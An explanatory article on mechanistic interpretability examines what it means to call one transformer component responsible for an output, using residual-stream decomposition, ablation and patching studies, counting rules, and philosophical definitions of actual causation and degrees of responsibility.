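# Whether a single component of a transformer can be held responsible for its output

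## The residual stream and four meanings of "responsible"

Transformers are the dominant neural network design for language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and scores every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model scores "Paris" highest. Dozens of layers and thousands of smaller parts lie between the text and that score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks, often single out one of these parts (a layer, an attention head or a neuron) as responsible for the answer. Whether such a claim can be true depends on how a transformer combines the outputs of its parts and on what "responsible" means.

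### From the prompt to the answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. "The capital of France is" typically becomes five tokens. The list for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model then turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which has 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss-120b. So the model starts with one vector at each of the five positions.

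The layers change these vectors by adding to them. A standard layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; some authors write "feed-forward network"). Each block computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the one already there. Write h_l for the vector at some position after layer l, a_l for the output of that layer's attention block and m_l for the output of its MLP block. Then

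h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

and, applying the rule from the first layer to the last layer L,

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the embedding. The running total is the residual stream. This way of looking at transformers goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. The picture has lasted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use the same sum and call the view behind it central to mechanistic interpretability.

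An attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes the result through its own matrices and adds it to the stream. Code usually joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, the final vector at any position is therefore the sum of one embedding, 2,304 head outputs and 36 MLP outputs, or 2,341 vectors in all, leaving out constant bias terms.

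The MLP block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each result of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron, and the block's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. In gpt-oss, the block contains 128 smaller networks called experts, and a router selects four of them for each token. Only attention moves information between positions. The model's answer comes from the last position, which holds "is", and the embedding of "is" contains nothing about France, so some attention head must have brought that information over.

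The sum is exact, but its terms are not independent, so it shows what the final vector is made of without showing what caused each part. The attention output a_20 is computed from the stream after layer 19, so it depends on what earlier layers added at its own position and, through attention, at other positions. Changing one head in layer 3 therefore generally changes every later term. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads add the negative of what earlier layers had put into the stream, which frees space for other information.

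The model normalises the final vector before computing an answer from it. In the common variant, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and applies learned weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so strictly no component's share is independent of the others. In any single run, though, the divisor is the same number for every term. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that holding this number constant makes the normalisation a linear map plus a constant, so the result can still be broken down into terms.

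The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per token. The product with a token's column is that token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A logit means little by itself, because adding ten to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often use the logit of the answer minus the logit of a chosen rival, usually called the logit difference and here called the margin. If the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is 5, the model gives "Paris" about 148 times the probability of "Rome", because the ratio is e to the power of the margin. A component's direct contribution is the amount its own output adds to the margin at this last step.

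Some recent models depart from the plain addition rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with a widened residual stream and learned matrices that mix its parts at every layer. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), the stream in such designs becomes several parallel vectors. One matrix combines them into a layer's input, another distributes the layer's output among them, and a third mixes their old contents. Every later mixing step therefore acts on an early layer's output before it reaches the end. The same paper notes that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The sum above applies to the standard design, and most of the evidence about responsible components comes from models with that design.

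### What could be the responsible part

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts causal studies of neural networks by the unit each study treats as a possible cause. From coarse to fine, the main candidates are a whole layer, one block within it, a single head, a single neuron, and a direction in activation space.

"Layer 20" can mean what the layer adds to the stream, a_20 + m_20, or the stream as it stands after that layer. Replacing the stream replaces the accumulated output of twenty layers at that position, so a strong effect identifies a point in the computation rather than a component. Position also matters because the same MLP block produces different vectors at "France" and "is", and an experiment can replace one and leave the other in place.

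The choice of unit can also change which components count as responsible. If each of a layer's 64 heads adds a little in the same direction, the layer may matter a great deal even though no single head does. Two heads may also each add a lot with opposite signs, so their contributions cancel and the layer as a whole appears to do little.

A researcher can examine a model's heads and neurons one by one, but a third kind of candidate, directions, can't be listed this way because there are infinitely many. Each direction is a fixed mixture of many coordinates, and finding a useful one takes an extra tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations. A direction also adds nothing to the stream by itself. Several components can add vectors along the same direction, so finding the direction for "Paris" does not identify the component that put it there. Superposition, in which a model represents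 more features than its space has dimensions, is a separate question from whether many components contribute to an output.

### Ablation and patching

To find out what a component does for an answer, researchers replace its output during a run, let the rest of the model compute as usual, and compare. The size of the effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

where M is some measure of the output, often the margin. The two main procedures differ in what they put in the component's place.

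Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the particular prompt, either zero or the component's average output over many prompts. If setting the MLP output of layer 20 to zero reduces the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" from 5 to 2, the effect is 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that zeros can push the model away from its natural range of activations, which makes it hard to tell a missing contribution from general damage.

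Ablation also removes all the information in a component's output at once, which may include that the text is English, that it states a fact about a place, and which place it is. Patching is more selective because it replaces the output with the one the same component produced on a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the MLP outputs, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one of these outputs overwritten by its saved counterpart, and checks how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so any change comes from components that deal with the landmark. However, patching does not detect a component that does the same job on both prompts, no matter how important that job is. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the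 leader of" will not reveal what makes the answer a country.

### Four things the word can mean

In the earlier example, the transformer completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher who calls one component responsible for that answer may be making any of four claims.

The component may have written the answer, meaning that its own output, as one term of the final sum, raises "Paris" above the rival answers. We can read this contribution from the actual run without intervening.

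"Responsible" can also mean that the component was needed, so that without it the answer would have been different. This is half of the philosopher David Lewis's test for causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point. The other half is that the effect does occur when the cause is in place. A researcher can test whether the component was needed by ablating it, or by running the France prompt with the component's output from "The capital of Italy is" patched in. The result depends on what counts as a different answer. In the made-up case above, the margin fell from 5 to 2, so the component strengthened the answer, but the model still preferred "Paris" to "Rome" without it.

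The third claim is that the component was enough to produce the answer. To test this, the researcher reverses the patch, running the Italy prompt with the component's output from the France run inserted, and sees whether "Paris" comes out. A positive result means the component was enough when the rest of the network was working, since the later layers still process what they receive. The test also overstates the role of late components because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an output saved from layer N was computed with correct versions of everything in the layers before it and can include their results. For circuits, which are groups of connected components, Barez and colleagues describe a stricter test that patches everything outside the circuit with values from the other prompt.

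Finally, the answer may have been settled at the component, meaning that "Paris" became the leading candidate there and stayed in the lead until the end. Researchers look for this point by applying the final readout to the stream at earlier layers. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applied this method to GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with a prompt asking for the capital of Poland. After layer 18 the leading token was "Poland". The MLP block of layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", and it did not change again.

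One of these claims can be true of a component while another is false, because a component can affect the answer through later components as well as directly, and because components work in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together by raising the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron removes the answer, so both are needed. In a run on random words, restoring only the neuron, which writes the answer, brings "Prize" back, but restoring only the head does not.

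Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They found that early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention heads in higher layers usually pull out the right one and carry it to the end of the prompt. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer dropped by up to 60%. The output of an early MLP block at "Music" is not a term in the sum at "by", so its direct contribution to the answer is zero, even though the answer may depend on it.

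A component can also settle an answer without being enough to produce it. Merullo and colleagues took the kind of vector that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and put it into runs on unrelated nonsense prompts. Each prompt repeated three random words and a country's name, and stopped just before the country was due again, so the model was about to name it. The correct capital rose from about tenth place to third on average, but it came first in only 21.3% of cases, and they had to replace the MLP outputs of six layers to achieve this. This is decent evidence that the vector carries something like "go from country to capital", but much weaker evidence that a single layer's output is enough to produce the answer.

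A large contribution need not be specific to the question. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced credit for an answer backwards through GPT-2 small on a task with a known circuit. Components in the first layer behaved like a constant offset, receiving high credit both on every task prompt and on matched prompts without the task. Credit to the components already known to have a causal role collapsed on the matched prompts.

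Results for one model may also not hold for another. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports ablations in which MLP blocks matter more than attention for factual answers, in line with the older work on GPT-2. But in models based on Qwen, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers at the subject's last token contribute more to recalling a fact than MLP blocks do. A claim that a component is responsible for an answer therefore has to specify the model as well as the meaning of "responsible".

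## The component that writes the answer

The claim "this component wrote the answer" is the easiest of the four to check, because it takes one run of the model and some arithmetic. The arithmetic is exact, but it is harder to read the result as a division of credit, because many of the contributions cancel each other out.

### Splitting the margin

The final vector h at the last position is a sum of terms c_1, c_2, c_3 and so on: the embedding, one output for each head and one for each MLP block. Suppose the candidates are "Paris" and "Rome", with unembedding columns u_Paris and u_Rome. The model divides h by ρ, the root mean square of its entries, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight (γ is the list of these weights) and takes the product with each token's column. The margin is the difference between the two products:

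margin = (u_Paris − u_Rome) · (γ ⊙ h) / ρ

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The weights can just as well go with the columns. With w = γ ⊙ (u_Paris − u_Rome), the margin is w · h / ρ, and because h is a sum,

margin = (w · c_1)/ρ + (w · c_2)/ρ + (w · c_3)/ρ + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution. It is large if the component's output is long and points along w, zero if the output is at right angles to w, and negative if it favours "Rome". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used this identity to check their measurements. In Qwen3-4B, the contributions they recorded added up to the model's own margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms. For answers of one token, a margin in nats is the same number as a difference in logits.)

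All the terms share the divisor ρ, which cancels out of any ratio between them and so has no effect on a component's share. But a component can change the margin through ρ without contributing to it directly. If an MLP block adds a long vector at right angles to w, its direct contribution is zero, but it increases ρ, which shrinks every other contribution in proportion. This makes the model less confident, but it cannot put "Rome" ahead, because dividing the margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

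The divisor is also a reason to measure margins rather than single logits in ablations. Removing components usually shortens h, so ρ falls and the logits scale up together. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that in GPT-2 the answer's raw logit and its margin changed in opposite directions in about 40% of cases.

A component's contribution to a margin also depends on the rival token. A head that raises "Paris" and "Rome" by the same amount contributes nothing to the margin between them, even if it is the reason the model names a city at all. Oskin, like Chen and colleagues, avoids picking a rival by subtracting the average column of the whole vocabulary from the answer's column. The contribution then measures how much a component raises the answer relative to the average token.

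### Net and absolute counting

A component's share of the answer is undefined without a rule for counting contributions. Suppose five components contribute +6, +4, +1, −5 and −4, for a margin of 2. The largest contribution is 30% of the total of the absolute values (20), 55% of the positive total (11), and 300% of the net (2).

The rule also determines how many components seem to be involved. The first component alone is enough to reach 90% of the net (1.8), but it takes two components to reach 90% of the positive total and four to reach 90% of the absolute total. None of these rules tests which components the answer needs. If nothing else reacted, removing the +6 would leave a margin of −4 and removing the +4 would leave −2, so the answer needs both. Removing the +1 would leave a margin of +1, so the answer would stay the same.

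Oskin measured how much the counting method matters in practice. The study's base model is a 12-layer network that Oskin trained using the GPT-2 small design. It has 46,080 components, each either a neuron or an attention channel (one of the 64 numbers that a head computes at a position). In both cases, a single number scales a fixed vector. Oskin took 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3, and counted the components needed to reach 90% of the total. The median was 23,971 by absolute counting, 11,974 when counting only positive contributions, and 53 by net counting.

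According to the paper's abstract, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token are, at the median over 18 models, seven times those pushing toward it. According to the introduction, they are seven times the net contribution. Only the introduction's version is arithmetically possible, because if the opposing contributions were seven times the supporting ones, the total would be negative and the components would jointly push against the token the model chose. When the opposing contributions are seven times the net, a net of 1 comes from +8 and −7. In the base model the ratio is about 20, so a net of 1 comes from roughly +21 and −20.

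The figure of 53 therefore rests on a large cancellation. The top 53 components supply 0.9 of the net, and the other 46,000 or so contribute about +20 and −20, which the net count leaves out because they offset each other. Whether it is fair to leave them out depends on what they do. Oskin argues that they are mostly upkeep. A fixed linear map of the incoming vector, the same for every prediction, accounts for 74% of what a layer adds to the stream. Oskin also looked for components that suppress a particular rival token, and found that the push against the runner-up was no different from the push against any other token. This is reasonable evidence that the negative contributions are not a second mechanism promoting another answer, but it doesn't make the net count a measure of credit.

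### Fifty-three, thirteen and eight

Two interventions in the same study test whether the model's answer depends on the components that contribute most to it. In one, Oskin removed the largest contributors at the position of the prediction, in order, until the answer changed. This took a median of 13 removals, while removing the same number of random components changed at most 5% of predictions. However, the answer's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions, because the remaining components compute something different once the others are gone.

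The other intervention keeps a small set of components at the last position and sets every other neuron and attention channel there to zero. The kept components then recompute their outputs from what is left. At the median, eight components still produced the same token. All other positions ran normally, so the attention channels among the eight could read everything the full model had computed about the earlier text. Eight components at the last position are enough when they have access to those results, but they could not replace the whole network.

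Setting everything else to zero also removes the components that count against the answer, which makes the test easier. In the five-term example, the component that contributes +1 would be enough by itself if the other four were zero. Real predictions are harder to reproduce, presumably because the answer has to outscore the whole vocabulary and because components depend on each other for their inputs. In Oskin's test, eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest direct contributors did so in only 7% of cases. These figures exclude the 12% of sampled predictions that the token embedding produces by itself.

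The eight components are not the only set that works, either. Oskin found them with a search that is given the right token and adds and removes components until a small set produces it. When the search started from random components instead, it usually succeeded again, but about a fifth of the time the two sets had no components in common. The model seems to contain several small groups that could each finish the same answer.

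The same pattern appears in twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Between 31 and 330 components account for 90% of the net, compared with 3,291 to 210,394 by absolute counting. The median sufficient set has between 2 and 16 components, depending on the model, and has 2 in both 7-billion-parameter models. The sufficient sets deserve less weight than the other counts because the search often failed. For Qwen2.5 7B, it found a set for 32 of 60 predictions, and the median covers only those 32.

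Even the components in these short lists rarely write the answer alone. Oskin compared the direction of each contributor's output with the direction that would favour the predicted token, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A typical contributor scored 0.07 and the strongest about 0.16, while the sum of their outputs scored 0.45. Each contributor promotes a group of related tokens, such as "has", "have" and "was", and the sum picks out one of them. Oskin found one model in which a single component carried 90% of a prediction and could change it alone, but that model came from a failed training run, the worst of eight.

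### Many heads for an arbitrary label

Gao and Gao studied a different kind of answer and found that many components contribute to it. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints. Each prompt ends with a new sentence, which the model has to label. The model could not have learned what the labels mean from its training text, so it must work this out from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

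In Qwen3-4B, several groups of heads produce the answer. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence into the vector at its label token, all along one shared direction. No single writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect. At the last position, about ninety reader heads compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and collect the matching labels. Copier heads in the last six layers convert these labels into logits. About two dozen brake heads suppress whichever label appeared most recently. Ablating the brake heads together raised the margin by 1.39 nats and made the model favour the most recent label.

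The direct contributions differ considerably from this description. On intact prompts the margin averaged 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 and attention in the readers' layers only 0.14, while late MLP blocks subtracted 0.11. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats. When Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, the margin swung by 1.33 nats, and it took 14 heads to account for half of the swing and 46 to account for 80%. The 1.3 nats they call the answer is the size of this swing, about twice the average margin on intact prompts.

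Why so many? A single reader already attends more to the right labels than to the wrong ones, so a lack of information in each head is not the obvious reason. Gao and Gao propose that each head is too weak a writer, and they put a bound on it:

direct contribution of head i ≤ m_i · ‖W_i Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

Here m_i is the share of the head's attention on the relevant label tokens, Δv is the difference between the vectors it reads there for the two labels, and W_i is the matrix through which it writes. The bound holds because the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. If no head can contribute more than β, and the heads produce a margin M directly, then at least M/β heads, rounded up, must contribute. With the measured maximum of 0.2 as β, a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads, and the actual margin of 0.68 needs at least four. The swing of 1.33 also needs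 at least four, since each head can change its contribution by up to 0.4, from +0.2 to −0.2.

The bound is just algebra, but when Gao and Gao tested the explanation built on it, the effect was smaller than they had predicted. They expected that ablating the seven copier-layer heads with the largest direct contributions would reduce the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It reduced the margin by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.56 to an increase of 0.24, which they count as weak support.

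A second test was more direct. If there are many readers only because each is weak, amplifying a few should make up for removing the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats with one kind of label and 0.25 with another. But removing the other seventeen of the twenty main readers lowered the margin by 0.89 and 0.50 nats, and amplifying the remaining three fourfold still left losses of 0.46 and 0.44. Amplifying them eightfold gave a worse result. The seventeen must carry something that the three lack, so limited output is at best part of the reason there are so many readers. Gao and Gao leave open why training spread the work this way.

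### Why the two counts differ

The counts of two components and ninety heads seem to contradict each other, and neither the choice of unit nor the choice of model explains the difference. A head contains many channels, so counting by head should give smaller numbers. When Oskin counted whole heads instead of channels, the count for the base model fell from 53 to 24. Both studies also included Llama-3.2-3B. In Oskin's tests, 4 components were enough for a typical prediction in that model, and removing 14 changed the prediction. In Gao and Gao's tests, no single head in the model's upper layers moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats.

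The task probably explains much of the difference. Oskin used ordinary text and kept only confident predictions, having found that less confident ones depend on more components. In the label task, a margin of 0.68 nats makes the right label only about twice as likely as the wrong one. The model must also retrieve an arbitrary label from the prompt, whereas many continuations of ordinary text follow from grammar and common phrases.

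The two studies also counted different things. Oskin searched for the smallest set that keeps the right token in first place with everything else at that position silent. Gao and Gao listed the heads that take part, and asked how much of the margin a set preserves. Keeping 79 heads and the late MLP blocks at the last position, and replacing the other heads there with their outputs from comparable prompts, preserved about 60% of the margin. With 189 heads, the margin exceeded that of the intact model, since many of the heads left out were brakes. When the replacement was an average over ordinary text instead, the named heads preserved nothing, and neither did a random set. (In these tests too, all other positions ran normally.)

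The results are closer when the measures are more similar. In a small model, 24 heads and neurons account for 90% of the net effect, and in a larger one, 46 heads account for 80% of a change in output. Neither study ran its test on the other's task, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to the task.

### The last writer and the source

A direct contribution credits the last component to write a piece of information, which may have come from an earlier component. Gao and Gao compared two prompts that differed only in the class of one example sentence. Patching the outputs of twenty readers from the second run into the first reproduced 60% of the difference in output. Only about a third of the readers' effect went straight to the logits. Late attention heads passed on between a quarter and a third of it, and late MLP blocks about 40%. So the readers are a main source of the answer,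 even though the copiers write most of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the readers' effect reached the logits directly.

Two other heads in Qwen3-4B are a clearer example. They sit just before most of the readers and record the class of the new sentence. Patching these two alone moved the margin by 0.53 of the 1.33 nats, or 40% of the swing. With the later attention queries and MLP blocks held at their original values, the effect shrank to 0.01 nats, so the pair wrote almost none of the answer directly.

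Gao and Gao conclude that a single responsible head cannot exist. The gain bound supports this conclusion if "responsible" means having written the whole margin, but it doesn't limit what a head can do through other heads.

Oskin gives an example from ordinary text in which the model continues "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". Forty-two components carry 90% of the net contribution. Yet removing just one attention channel in the second layer from the intact model changed the answer. That channel feeds a neuron in the eleventh layer, which feeds a neuron in the last layer that promotes "have" above every other token. Oskin also found that direct contributions overstate the importance of late layers in general. In the base model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the later half's top 16 components changed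 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half's.

Tracing the credit backwards corrects for this, but it spreads the credit over many more components. Oskin started with the 81 direct contributors in GPT-2, added the components that fed them, and repeated this until no new ones appeared, by which point the set had grown to 984. Chen and colleagues automate a similar trace. They start from the direct contributions, hold the attention weights and neuron activations at their values in the run, and divide each component's credit among the earlier components that fed it. Their scores for how strongly components feed one another ranked components within a layer similarly to ablation, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96.

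The counting problem recurs at every step of such a trace, because dividing by a small net total inflates the shares, and this inflation multiplies with depth. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for the divisor. The trace also has no natural stopping point before the words of the prompt, because the readers got the labels from the label tokens and the writers got the classes from the example sentences.

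### What the sum does not imply

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the usual view that researchers can break a prediction down by component because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all components. In this view, the additive structure also supports methods such as the logit lens, which applies the final readout to earlier layers. Hewitt objects to part of this in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, arguing that adding up the outputs does not make the network linear in any way that helps much.

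Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream after layer 10. In a linear network, the final vector would change by v or by some simple function of v. In a transformer, every later term changes too, through normalisation, the nonlinear MLP blocks and attention to other positions, so the researcher cannot predict the new result from the old sum.

Hewitt adds that the same reasoning would make every neural network linear. In a plain network without residual connections, the last vector is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one for the last layer and zero for the others, but this doesn't make the network linear.

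The objection doesn't undermine the direct contribution, because the split uses only the sum and the last step, from the final vector to the logits, with ρ held at its value in the run. Hewitt accepts that this last step is linear. The split is also more informative in a transformer than in a plain network, where the last layer would get all the credit by construction. An early head's output can still be present in a transformer's final vector, and the split measures how much it adds there.

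A component's contribution can't be read as a prediction of what would happen without it. Oskin's removals had at most about half the predicted effect, which gives an idea of how far off such a prediction can be. Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works well in practice, but he insists that such methods be justified by their results, since the architecture does not guarantee that they will work.

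In some models, splitting an MLP block's contribution among its neurons requires one more assumption. OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so each neuron's contribution depends on a second divisor that all the neurons in the block share. Oskin holds that divisor constant too.

### Models that do more than add

Several recent models have replaced the plain sum between layers. One approach, hyper-connections, is the design with parallel streams that *DeepSeek-V4* uses. DeepSeek proposed its constrained version in *mHC* (2025), and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) has a modified form with four streams. Write X_l for the table of streams after layer l, with one row per stream. Then

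X_l = R_l X_(l−1) + p_l F_l

where F_l is the layer's output vector, p_l is a column of numbers that distributes it over the streams, and R_l is the matrix that mixes the old streams. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that F_l reaches the end as R_L … R_(l+1) p_l F_l. The matrices mix streams with each other but never mix the coordinates within a stream, so each stream ends up with F_l multiplied by some number. If the readout takes a weighted sum of the streams, the layer's direct contribution is

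g_l · (w · F_l)/ρ

where the factor g_l collects all the later mixing.

The split therefore still holds in an altered form. In the standard design g_l is always 1, whereas here it varies by layer and can vary by token. Unconstrained mixing matrices can amplify or weaken a signal as their effects multiply over many layers (*xHC*, 2026). In the constrained version, the entries of R_l are non-negative and each row and column sums to one, so if the readout adds the streams, later mixing has no effect on g_l, which is the sum of the numbers in p_l. *DeepSeek-V4* also keeps the numbers in p_l non-negative, so with the same readout the sign of a layer's output cannot be reversed.

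The model computes these matrices from the streams, so ablating a component can change them. The split holds only if they, like ρ, stay fixed. *Ablate and Rescue* froze them in experiments that set two streams of a four-stream, 781-million-parameter model to zero and then restored one. When streams 0 and 1 were set to zero, restoring only stream 0 undid 84% of the damage on average, and restoring only stream 1 undid 59%. A stream is therefore another candidate for the responsible part, though standard transformers do not have such streams.

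The other approach is Attention Residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule:

input to layer l = α_(l,0) v_0 + α_(l,1) v_1 + … + α_(l,l−1) v_(l−1)

Here v_0 is the embedding, the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights α are positive and add up to one. According to the Kimi website (Kimi, 2026), this design is used in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

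If the readout uses the same kind of mixture, a layer's direct contribution is its weight times (w · v_i)/ρ, again with the weights held at their values in the run. Because the weights add up to one, a larger weight for one output means smaller weights for others, so a component can reduce another's contribution by receiving more weight. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within a group of layers and gives each finished group a single weight. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group spans four ordinary transformer layers, including their attention and MLP parts.

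These weights are visible in every run, but by themselves they don't establish which layers mattered. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested this with ablations on two models. In a standard model fitted with a preset preference for recent layers, the weights only reproduced that preference. A model trained with Attention Residuals from the start showed three localised causal effects, but the ablations were needed to establish them.

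## What it takes for one component to be the cause

In law, something passes the but-for test if the outcome would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three definitions of what caused a particular event. Under all three, anything that passes the test is a cause. However, a component can fail the test and still have produced the answer.

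### Two rocks and one bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so neither throw caused the breakage by the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. Neither throw passes the test here either, although Suzy's rock plainly broke the bottle.

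Both cases fit into a small network. For overdetermination, let two neurons have activations a_1 = a_2 = 1, and let a later block compute

y = ReLU(a_1 + a_2) − ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network answers "Paris" if y is at least 1. With both neurons active, y = 2 − 1 = 1. With one removed, y = 1 − 0 = 1. Only removing both brings y down to 0.

For preemption, let a component with output a = 1 write to the answer and also suppress a backup b, which receives its own signal t = 1:

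b = ReLU(t − a)
y = a + b

In the intact run, b is 0 and a supplies all of y. If a researcher sets a to zero, b rises to 1 and y stays the same. Setting t to zero also leaves y the same. In this example, a corresponds to Suzy's throw, t to Billy's throw, and b to Billy's rock hitting the bottle. The direct contributions correctly identify a as the cause, since a contributes 1 and b contributes 0, but the ablations do not.

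### Actual causes and sufficient sets

Halpern's solution is to hold some other parts of the system at the values they actually had. Write X for one or more component outputs, x for their values in the run, φ for the outcome (say, that the model answers "Paris"), M for the network and u for the prompt. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both occurred in the run.
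- AC2: There are other components W, with actual values w, and alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if we change X to x′ and hold W where it was, the outcome no longer occurs.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption network, the component a, which corresponds to Suzy's throw, is an actual cause because setting it to 0 while holding b at 0 gives y = 0. The signal t, which corresponds to Billy's throw, is not an actual cause, because a still supplies the answer whatever we hold fixed.

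In the overdetermination network, changing one neuron never changes the output, so the pair is the cause and each neuron is only part of it. Halpern reaches the same verdict about a forest fire when lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. The two earlier definitions, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, also allow other variables to take values they did not actually have. Under those definitions, the lightning and the match are separate causes in both cases.

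The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Each neuron in the overdetermination network passes because that neuron alone is sufficient. The outcome therefore has two causes under Wright's test but one joint cause under Halpern's definition. A researcher who says "this neuron caused the answer" would be correct by Wright's test, but by Halpern's definition the neuron is only part of the cause.

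Preemption is harder for the NESS test. The component a passes, but so does t, since t = 1 guarantees the answer whatever a does. To exclude t, the test has to require that every step from the set to the outcome took place. t then fails because the backup never fired. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a formal definition based on Wright's idea and states conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

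### Degrees of responsibility and shares of credit

Causation in these definitions is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, every supporter is critical, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. Suzy, whose rock arrived first, gets 1/2 because Billy's throw would have to go, and Billy gets 0 because he is not a cause.

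The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total instead. Let v(S) be 1 if the components in the set S produce the answer together and 0 if they don't, and let n be the number of components. The share of component i is

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

summed over all sets S that leave out i. This is the same as adding the components one by one in a random order and asking how often i is the one that completes the answer.

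Suppose there are three active components, A, B and C, and any two are enough to produce the answer. Removing one leaves two, so single removal gives each a score of 0. One other component must be removed before removing a given component destroys the answer, so k = 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. If the components are added in a random order, the answer appears when the second is added. Each component is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The table also includes a case in which the answer needs A and either B or C.

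| Case | Component | Single removal | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B, C | each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A with B or C | A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A with B or C | B and C, each | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

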